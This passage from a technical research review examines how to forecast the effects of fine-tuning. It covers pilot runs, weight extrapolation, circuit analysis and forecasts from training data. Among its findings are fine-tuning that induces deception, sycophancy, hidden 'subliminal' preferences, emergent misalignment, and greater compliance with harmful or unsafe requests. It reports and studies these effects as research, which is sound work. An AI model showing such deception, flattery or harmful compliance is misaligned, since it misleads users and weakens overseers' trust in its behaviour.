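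Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training pilots with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each one. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model with very low rates.

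They also proved a version of this result for random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the output weights. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as in an infinitely wide model, where training amounts to kernel regression.

### What a very low learning rate may hide

The proof covers only random-feature models, which can't learn new features. Learning new features is the outcome that a mechanistic forecaster most wants to detect. The language models in the experiments could learn features, but a very low learning rate probably kept them closer to the kernel regime. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

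The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x shows the problem. Suppose again that both weights start at 0.1 and that the label for x = 1 is 1 higher than the initial output. This table shows the result of gradient descent on half the squared error:

| Learning rate | Steps | Each weight at the end | Share of the output change that the linear approximation explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.005 | 18% |
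| 0.001 | 100 | 0.11 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1.005 | 18% |

After 100 steps at the low rate, the network appears to be in the kernel regime, but only because its weights have hardly changed. With 100 times as many steps, it ends up in the same place as the network with the higher rate. So a low learning rate with an ordinary number of steps makes kernel behaviour more likely, but a low rate alone doesn't guarantee it.

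There is some evidence that a pilot run with a lower learning rate than the full run could lead to a wrong mechanistic forecast. In one of Jain and colleagues' counting models, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was large enough. In a pilot with a very low rate, attention would have stayed on the old letter, and the forecaster would probably have predicted that the full run would keep the old counter.

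Pilots with a low learning rate can still be the right choice for ranking datasets. To forecast a mechanism, it would be safer to run at least one pilot at the learning rate planned for the full run and check whether the circuit tests give the same result as at the low rate.

### Extending a short run

Forecasters can also train the full-sized model for a short time and extrapolate its weights. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, did this for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Their method has three steps for each weight matrix:

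1. Subtract the starting weights from every early checkpoint, and find the single direction that best accounts for the changes.
2. Fit a straight line to the distance travelled in that direction at each training step.
3. Extend the line to a later step and add the predicted change to the starting weights.

The table gives accuracy (%) on the MATH benchmark, where the full run took 500 steps.

| Model | Before training | After the full run | Extrapolated | Share of the run used |
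|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 20% |

The match is close, but much of the improvement came early. For the smallest model, the weights extrapolated to step 100 already scored 67.8%, which left less than four percentage points to predict. Extrapolating too far can also lower accuracy. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler version that extended a straight line through the weights at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked when the line was extended to around step 900 and fell beyond that.

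A model's mechanism can change even when its weights follow a straight path. If a and b in the two-weight network both grow at a steady rate, their product grows faster and faster. Similarly, a new connection between two components could contribute almost nothing early in a run and a great deal later, even though the path stays straight.

The extrapolated weights form a complete model, so a researcher could search it for circuits and record a forecast of the mechanisms before running the remaining 80% to 85% of the training. Wei and colleagues tested only accuracy. They also cite earlier findings that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviours the base model already has, so their success may not extend to runs that create new ones.

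### Do the circuits match?

Comparing circuits across model sizes is harder than comparing them before and after fine-tuning, because a component such as head 3 of layer 21 in a large model has no fixed counterpart in a small one. Researchers have to match components by what they do rather than by their position.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The smallest model that could do this task has 160 million parameters. In that model, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name, Mary.

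Each step of this algorithm was scored by how much it contributed, at checkpoints of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. For this task, a small or short pilot would have identified roughly the right algorithm.

A small or short pilot run would have predicted the circuit's individual components less reliably. In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads could take over. The larger models also used a type of head that the smallest model's circuit lacked. Across four tasks, the average number of components in a circuit increased with model size (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9).

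A forecast of "reuse" needs to state whether it concerns the algorithm or the components that carry it out. If new attention heads take over the same algorithm, a researcher checking the algorithm would see no important change, but switching off the old heads might show that the model no longer needs them.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives a clearer example of a late change. It follows how Pythia models learn to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model got 99.0% of test pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, when accuracy was 94.8%. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

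The important neurons were more stable. At step 18,000, 21 neurons at the subject's position were enough to control at least half of the behaviour, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. However, many neurons changed which head they worked through. In this report's terms, the change in the billion-parameter model looks more like rewiring than complete replacement, especially since one of the early heads kept a minor role.

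All of this evidence comes from pretraining. The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, which found that circuits changed less from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy levelled off. That is encouraging for short pilots that run until the changes become small. But small changes can add up, and the rates of change don't measure how closely an early circuit resembles the final one.

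Among the three models fine-tuned on addition and subtraction in the same study, the largest, OPT-6.7B, had the highest rates of change in both nodes and edges. A pilot on the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, would have underestimated OPT-6.7B's rates. But the three models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

### A pilot that stops too early

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the counting model on strings, 95% of which have one more *b* than *a*. The model first learns the wrapper, "count the *a*'s and add one", and later builds a separate *b* counter. The figures below are hypothetical.

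| Training step | Accuracy on all strings | Accuracy on strings that break the pattern | Accuracy on all strings with the old *a* head off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 40% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stopping a pilot at step 1,000 leads to the wrong forecast. At that step, the model is 95% accurate, and switching off the old head ruins its accuracy. The forecaster correctly concludes that the model is reusing its *a* counter and predicts that the full run will do the same. By step 10,000, however, the model has replaced that counter and no longer needs it.

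Another 200-step pilot would not reveal the mistake, because it would also point to reuse. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as one of external validity. A well-run pilot can give a reliable answer about small or short runs, but that answer may not hold for the full run. Experiments with small models alone can't show whether it does, so researchers have to check some of the predictions at a larger scale.

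In this example, the forecaster could at least have noticed that the model failed on every string that broke the pattern, so those errors could still drive changes to the model during training. There was no such warning sign in the subject-verb case, because the model was already almost perfect before its leading heads changed.

Small models have a similar limitation. König and colleagues note that researchers can't study a behaviour in small models if it appears only above a certain scale. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a possible example from fine-tuning, in which the same worked solutions clearly helped only the largest model.

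König and colleagues also warn against using one kind of training as a stand-in for another. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same examples several times to estimate how much it would memorise from seeing them once in pretraining, and they tend to overestimate the leakage. Using circuits from pretraining to judge fine-tuning pilots carries the same kind of risk, though the inference runs from pretraining to fine-tuning.

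So far, pilot runs have successfully predicted only losses, dataset rankings and benchmark accuracy. Testing whether they can also predict mechanisms would require some tasks where the mechanism changes late in training.

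## Can behaviour after fine-tuning be forecast from the training data?

A pilot run takes less compute than a full one, but the developer still has to train a model. Predicting the effects of training by reading the dataset, or passing it through the base model, would take even less. Researchers have tested such forecasts on models and datasets that the forecaster had never seen, which they have not done for most of the methods discussed so far. However, these forecasts were about the models' behaviour rather than their mechanisms.

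### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure meaningfully more common.

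Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle flaw in one subject, such as business advice that flatters the user's bad ideas. The researchers kept only examples that an AI safety monitor did not flag. Six more datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 are samples of real post-training data, most with a known share of flawed examples mixed in.

To find out what training did, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, before and after fine-tuning. Exactly one answer to each question shows the failure, and the score is how often the model picks it over 20 attempts. A failure mode has "emerged" if the change in the score passes two gates:

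1. The rise is statistically significant across the 200 questions.
2. The average rise is larger than μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets.

The second gate matters because fine-tuning on almost anything changes these scores a little. Suppose harmless training raises a model's deception score by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is then 0.8 points, so a rise of 0.6 would not count even if it were statistically significant. The researchers chose K for each model so that harmless training would pass this gate at most about 5% of the time.

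They held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for the test, and used only questions that paired a held-out model with a held-out dataset. The failure emerged in 95 of these 426 questions (22%).

### Four signals

The forecaster that Chen and colleagues propose combines four signals, all of which a developer can compute before training the target model on the new data:

- **Base rate (α):** how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs on weaker models.
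- **Coherence (γ):** how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure. One language model samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report, and another reads the report and gives the rating.
- **Spillover (B):** the dataset's highest coherence rating for any failure mode. Narrow flaws tend to spread, and B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that a dataset produced.
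- **Prior tendency (b):** how often the target model picks the failing answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b,

and each signal is in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, it is 48%, and if α is as well, it is 71%. Raising b by the same amount lowers that last figure to 67%. The negative weight on γ looks odd, but γ and B are almost the same number (their correlation is 0.97), and dropping γ leaves the results unchanged.

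| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals, combined by the regression | 0.801 |
| Four signals, given to a frontier model in its prompt | 0.785 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models turned out after training on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
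| Target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Prior tendency of the target model alone | 0.410 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The regression's Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for someone who knew the overall rate of 22% and always predicted it. The frontier model with the same four signals ranked the questions nearly as well as the regression, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

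### Reading the data or training a weaker model

The third row of the table resembles a pilot run, and it seems to do worse than reading the data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each method had an advantage the other lacked. The frontier models were given real outcomes from weaker models trained on the same dataset, although for some questions there were few or none. The regression had no outcomes from that dataset, but it was fitted to 2,336 earlier outcomes, which determined how much weight to give each signal. A stricter test would train a second regression on the weaker models' results.

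Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found that results from other models predicted the side effects of fine-tuning better than a description of the experiment did. They trained three models to show one of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured how the other traits changed. Results from the same fine-tuning on the other two models predicted these changes with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait, without any training, gave a correlation of 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, based on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of about 0.35. Some side effects would be hard to guess, such as cooperation training making a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

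In Chen and colleagues' test, the target model's prior tendency predicted emergence worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would give only 0.59. For any one failure mode, the models in which it emerged had tended to start with slightly lower scores. Chen and colleagues think this is largely a result of measuring emergence as a rise from the starting score.

Much of the forecaster's success comes from information about which failures are common and which datasets tend to cause them. The base rate alone scores 0.713 overall, but exactly 0.5 among questions about the same failure mode, because it gives every dataset the same forecast. Adding the two readings of the data raises the full forecaster's score on those questions to 0.79. But three of the four signals are the same for every target model, and the fourth adds little. Chen and colleagues call the system "mostly a dataset-level hazard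 estimator".

The headline figure is also less precise than you would expect from 426 questions, because they come from nine datasets, six of which are versions of one corpus, UltraChat. When the researchers redrew the split 200 times, AUROC had a median of 0.82 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, which is still clearly better than chance.

### From multiple choice to open conversation

Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster to clean data. It flagged 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, and models trained on the remaining 756 picked failing answers less often than models trained on all 1,000. For GPT-4.1, though, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better.

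Any benefit from cleaning the training data was too small to detect in open-ended conversation. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds long conversations with another and a judge rates the replies from 1 to 10 by how concerning they are. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the cleaned data. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned models is indistinguishable from zero and did not appear in shorter conversations.

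This counts against the cleaning method more than against the forecasts. UltraChat contained little to remove, and a forecaster can be right that a dataset is harmful without knowing which examples are responsible. But the researchers scored the forecasts only against multiple-choice answers, so we don't know how well the forecasts would predict a model's behaviour in conversation.

### Injecting the data into the untrained model

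Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, let the base model process the data instead of having another model read it. They call the task Data2Behavior. They run the base model on each training example, record its activations at the last token in every layer, and average them over the dataset to get h. Then they ask the untrained model test questions while adding a multiple of that average to its activations:

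ã = a + λh.

This average resembles a steering vector, but nothing is subtracted from it, so it contains whatever the examples have in common, including their format, topic and any hidden bias.

The main test used data that looks unrelated to a preference but still instils it. For instance, even after all text that mentioned pandas was removed, fine-tuning on the rest made the model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in per cent.

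| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but does not predict that the preference would become almost universal. The New York forecast has the wrong direction and is off by 80 points.

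Fine-tuning on ordinary control data also destroyed the preference for New York, leaving it at 0.8%, which makes the New York case less surprising. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar instability. When models were trained on data with no intended preference, traits that started with a higher probability fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Some of this is probably because a probability near zero has little room to fall. The paper recommends comparing a biased run with a control run rather than with the base model. In that comparison, the biased data did increase the preference for New York, from 0.8% to 3.4%, but a developer who wanted to predict the finished model's answers would still have been badly misled.

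### Choosing the injection strength

The larger problem is choosing the strength, λ. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result" as the prediction. When the average came from only four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model's output broke down. Someone who had chosen 3 in advance would have predicted that the preference would disappear.

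Wang and colleagues do not define "best". If it means closest to the fine-tuned model's behaviour, choosing it requires knowing the answer in advance, as does Chen, Zhu and Wang's choice of K. If it means the largest effect, the method can never forecast a decrease, because the range includes a strength of zero, which gives the base model's rate, and so the method could not have been right about New York.

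Another result casts doubt on whether the injected average represents the influence of the data. One dataset contained harmless instructions, some about safety. The model gave unsafe answers 40.8% of the time before fine-tuning on this dataset and 41.9% after. Adding the dataset's average to the original model at a strength of 2 raised the rate to 47.3%, but subtracting it also raised the rate, to 48.0%. If the average captured what the model would learn, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both disturbed the model's safety training, but not every disturbance raises the rate, since injecting random features lowered it to 35.7%.

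Chen and colleagues treat the target model's prior tendency as the closest approximation to Data2Behavior that they could run without access to activations. Its AUROC of 0.410 is weak evidence of how well Data2Behavior works, because the prior tendency doesn't depend on the training data.

### Comparing the data with something

A dataset's average activation includes much that the model already does. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) deals with this through a measure called projection difference. The forecaster takes a steering vector for a trait, scaled to length 1, and compares each training answer with the answer that the base model would have given to the same prompt:

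projection difference = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v.

Here v is the steering vector, yᵢ is the training answer to prompt xᵢ, yᵢ′ is the base model's own answer, and a is the average activation over an answer. Suppose the training answers average 3.0 along a sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers already average 2.8, the data would push it only slightly further toward sycophancy, whereas the push would be large if they average 0.5. The measure doesn't require a fine-tuned model or a choice of injection strength, but it covers only traits the forecaster already has a vector for.

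Preference data pairs each prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared these answers to forecast the effect of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large dictionary of features, and grouped features that tend to be active together. If a group was more active on the chosen answers than on the rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would make it more active in the model's own answers.

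They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after training. Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. More specific predictions, of how answers to particular kinds of prompt would change, accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may have had little effect on the answers to them.

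The method also showed that the dataset, a widely used one called Dolci, sometimes rewards answers that comply with unsafe requests. As predicted, the model became less safe on standard benchmarks after DPO.

Although this forecast is about internal features, it is mostly a forecast of behaviour, because Bhalla and colleagues measured the features on the answers the models wrote. A group of features that responds to bold text will become more active whenever the model writes more bold text, whatever mechanism produces that text.

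In one of their failures, they removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. Someone reading the filtered data would have had no reason to expect this. They suggest that other examples strengthened related behaviour the model had learned in an earlier stage of training.

### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A correct forecast of behaviour often leaves several mechanisms possible, as with Lžičař's two systems for adding numbers on a clock. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) also shows this in 30 small recurrent networks trained to detect whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but by the same standard for what counts as a circuit, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

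For a more practical case, suppose a developer correctly forecasts that fine-tuning a language model on a new dataset will make it careless with users' private data. This could happen in at least two ways.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides good evidence that fine-tuning reuses something the model already had. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers under two instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. From the difference between the activations, he found a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing random directions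 changed nothing. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any training. However, the evidence comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself.

The second route does not require bad advice in the training data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on appropriate answers, such as advice to researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about the personal data of app users. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, but results on general tests of misalignment hardly changed. Bakman and colleagues traced this to the base model's similar representations of the two kinds of question. Training shifted both representations in the same direction, which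 triggered the newly learned advice in the wrong context.

In both cases the developer's forecast about privacy would be correct, but the right response would differ. A reckless persona would probably cause problems on many subjects. For context confusion, adding general safety data did not reliably help, even when there was four times as much of it as training data, whereas adding examples about privacy did. A forecaster like Chen and colleagues' might also miss context confusion, because it looks for data that pushes towards misbehaviour and every training example is appropriate in its own context.

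Behaviour after fine-tuning can depend on the training method as well as the data. Hunter and colleagues brought out the same traits with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Within the same model, the side effects of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.42. Across different models trained with the same method, the correlation was 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 for GRPO. The side effects therefore depended more on the method than on the model, which suggests that the two methods produce the same trait through different internal changes. The researchers did not trace those changes.

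Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee a good behavioural forecast either. Nadaf used the first step of training to predict how far a model would come to favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. Across groups of prompts, the predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80, mostly because some prompts are easier to shift than others whatever the training data. The first step also pointed more strongly towards misalignment for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. But when the trained models answered freely, those trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

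The best behavioural forecaster nearly ignores the base model, which is its main weakness for predicting reuse. A forecast based only on the training data would be the same for a counting model with a weak *b* counter as for one with no *b* counter. That forecast could be right about the behaviour of both models without showing which of them had reused a counter.

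## Could models with known circuits settle which forecasts work?

A forecast that a model will reuse its *b* counter is hard to check if nobody knows whether the model has one. Researchers can plant the counter in a small network, so they know it is there before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they can switch it off and see whether the model still depends on it.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

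The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to set the weights without any training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer. It works roughly as follows:

1. List the program's operations, and work out which values each variable can take.
2. Turn each operation that moves information between positions into an attention head, and each operation on a single position into an MLP.
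3. Arrange these parts in layers, so that each one comes after the parts it depends on.
4. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and write out the weight matrices.

A model compiled to count the letter *a* has one head that divides its attention equally between every *a* and a marker at the start of the text. If there are w *a*'s, the marker receives a share x = 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers the count as 1/x − 1. For three *a*'s, the share is 1/4 and the MLP outputs 3.

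Most of the weights in a compiled model are zero, unlike those in a trained network. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to store each number's place in the order as a single quantity, whereas the compiled model used a separate direction for each place. So even this very restricted training changed how the model worked while barely affecting its answers. The compiler's description is reliable only for the base model, so researchers have to test the mechanism again after fine-tuning.

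### Fine-tuning a known counter

Jain and colleagues compiled one Tracr model that counts *a*'s and another that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, then fine-tuned each on a variant of its task. Training tended to be unstable because so many weights were zero, so they added a little random noise to the weights and avoided adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

Most of their main results come from models that learned to count through training. They pretrained transformers with about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random into longer sequences. The five kinds of task included counting a letter and finding where it occurs for the sixth time. Symbols at the start of each input specified the task and the letter.

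They then fine-tuned these models to count *b*'s. Depending on the run, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting problems in pretraining were about *b*, and 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more *b* than *a*.

Jain and colleagues call a pretrained capability strongly relevant if a simple transformation of it solves the whole new task, and weakly relevant if the transformation works only on the fine-tuning data. Counting *a*'s is weakly relevant here, because adding one to that count gives the wrong answer on strings that break the pattern. If the model could already count *b*'s, that ability would be strongly relevant.

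When *b* had been very rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings that fitted the pattern. It learned to count *b*'s in general only if the learning rate was high enough and some training strings broke the pattern. When *b* had been more common, the model learned to count *b*'s in general as long as some training strings broke the pattern.

### The evidence for wrappers

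Jain and colleagues used several methods to check whether the old counter had survived, the most convincing of which was pruning. They multiplied each neuron's weights by the gradient of the loss on counting *a*'s, which estimates how much deleting that neuron would reduce the loss. In models that had only a weakly relevant capability and were fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*'s and made the model worse at the new task, as we would expect if those neurons were a wrapper. Some recovery was likely because the researchers chose the neurons for their effect on counting *a*'s, but the small number needed is striking.

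They also trained linear probes on each layer. The probes usually recovered the number of *a*'s about as well as in the base model, and their accuracy dropped only when the capability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was higher. This suggests the fine-tuned models still computed the old count, but not that their answers depended on it.

Reverse fine-tuning, a method they introduced, retrains the fine-tuned model on its original task and measures how quickly the old behaviour returns. Models with a strongly relevant capability relearned to count *a*'s within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. Models pretrained to count *b*'s and then fine-tuned to count *a*'s for the first time took 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

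The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is fairly small, and it comes from the weakly relevant case, where the researchers claim to have found wrappers. A fast recovery could also mean that only some useful parts survived, such as the MLP that turns a head's output into a number. So I would give pruning more weight than reverse fine-tuning as evidence that the old mechanism is intact.

Another experiment shows that a test can miss a mechanism that survives fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues pretrained models with several symbols that all meant "count", then fine-tuned them to count *b*'s using only one of those symbols. The models could no longer count *a*'s when the input began with that symbol, but they still counted *a*'s perfectly with the other symbols if *b* had been common enough in pretraining.

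The researchers looked for similar effects in 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. In one method, they trained the model on prompts that requested twists, paired with stories that had none. This reduced the share of stories with twists to 12%, the same as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, the share was 44% to 56%, compared with 31% for the control. Pretraining had left something that made twists easier to relearn, but the researchers did not know the circuit for twists, so they could not check whether it had survived.

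### Planted shortcuts in images

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues planted a shortcut in the data instead of a circuit in the model. They added to photographs a small box whose position indicated the correct label. They trained image networks on datasets in which 60% to 90% of the photographs had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table gives accuracy (%) for networks originally trained with boxes in 60% of the photographs.

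| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photograph swapped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could recognise a photograph without a box, but when there was a box it mostly ignored the photograph. This isn't very surprising, because relying on boxes causes no errors on images that have none.

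Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if the straight path between their weights crosses a region of high loss, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering the neurons. Their connectivity-based method therefore pushes the network towards weights separated from the old ones by such a region, and trains it to represent images with and without boxes similarly. The resulting network ignored the boxes almost completely.

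Ordinary fine-tuning did change the mechanism when the learning rate was large. It also did so, even at a low learning rate, when every image in the original training had an informative box. That network had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so it had no mechanism to transfer to images without boxes and had to learn a new one.

Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean which properties of the input affect the answer. Two networks could rely on the same properties and still have different circuits. But Lubana and colleagues, like Jain and colleagues, found that the outcome of fine-tuning depends on what the model learned in pretraining, what the new data require and the learning rate.

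### Training a network to use a chosen circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between compiled and ordinary models. It contains 86 small transformers that were trained by gradient descent but have known circuits. All but one of the circuits come from Tracr programs.

The training method uses the same kind of swap as activation patching. Suppose the chosen circuit counts *a*'s, and the researchers replace the program's count for one string with its count for another. The program's answer changes accordingly, and training pushes the network to change its answer in the same way when its counting head receives the activation from the other string. The network could still do part of the computation outside the circuit, so the researchers also swap activations in components there and penalise the network if its answer changes.

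Training continued until the network responded correctly to every swap of both kinds on a validation set. The finished models' weights resemble those of ordinary networks much more than compiled weights do.

These models have some drawbacks for testing forecasts. Components outside the circuit don't affect the answer on inputs like those in training, but they might on different fine-tuning data. Some of these components did affect the answer when the researchers set their activations to zero, so the known circuits may not be entirely accurate. The gradients are also very small, which could explain why plain edge attribution patching worked poorly on these models. A forecasting method based on gradients might fail on them for the same reason but work on an ordinary model.

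### A study that would score the forecasts

None of these four projects recorded forecasts of reuse or replacement and then scored them. The closest existing test seems to be by Chen, Zhu and Wang, who compared predicted circuits with those of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They treat the fine-tuned model's circuit as "a robust ground truth" because the model reached 100% accuracy on the four tasks. But the model could reach that accuracy even if the researchers had misidentified its circuit.

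A study that met the four requirements for a validated forecast could go as follows:

1. **Vary what pretraining supplies.** Build base models with a strong *b* counter, a weak one or none. Build some of each by compiling, by InterpBench's method and by ordinary training, and confirm by intervention that each contains what it should.
2. **Vary what fine-tuning demands.** Change the share of strings that break the pattern, the learning rate and the length of the run.
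3. **Record the forecasts.** Use a set of development models to convert each method's readings into probabilities. Then make forecasts for new base models and new combinations of settings before fine-tuning them.
4. **Label the outcomes.** Fine-tune the models and apply a labelling rule fixed in advance, without looking at the forecasts.
5. **Score the forecasts.** Compare them with the base rate and with a rule that uses only the base model's score on the task.

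Labelling is much easier in models with known circuits, because researchers know which counters the base model had and can switch them off in the fine-tuned model. Doing this, and also testing the model on strings that break the pattern, separates the four outcomes of the counting example. Runs that never learn the task need a separate label.

Each intervention also needs a random control. Li and Subramani used one when testing circuits in OLMo-2-1B, late in its pretraining, on a multiple-choice task about colours. Switching off a circuit made of the top 10% of components harmed performance no more than switching off a random set of the same size. Switching off the top 30% cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while switching off random sets cut it to 38–63%. Without a control, a researcher who tested only the smaller circuit could have wrongly concluded that the model depended on those particular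 components.

The next table uses invented results to show how five forecasters might do on 40 new runs, ten for each combination of base model and data. The decimals are forecast probabilities of replacement, except in the last row.

| *b* counter in base model | Strings with one extra *b* | Replacements | Base rate | Probe | Data only | Short pilot | Probe and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
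| Weak | All | 0 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak | Few | 1 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| None | All | 0 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| None | Few | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Brier score** | | 8 of 40 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

In this example, replacement is common only when the base model has no *b* counter and the data require one. The probe detects whether the model has a counter but ignores the data, while the data-only forecaster can't tell whether the model has one. Each is slightly better than the base rate, and combining them is much better. The short pilot does worse than the base rate because it ends before the new counter replaces the old mechanism.

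Even a forecaster who knew the exact rate of replacement in each row would score 0.075, because runs with the same settings can end differently. The combined forecast's score is therefore close to the best possible. A real study would need many more than 40 runs to tell a score of 0.12 from one of 0.14, but this should be feasible with models of 3 million parameters.

The researchers set the 20% base rate by choosing how many runs of each kind to include. A method that was well calibrated in this study might not be on ordinary fine-tuning runs, where replacement could be much rarer or more common.

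### Would the winner work on real models?
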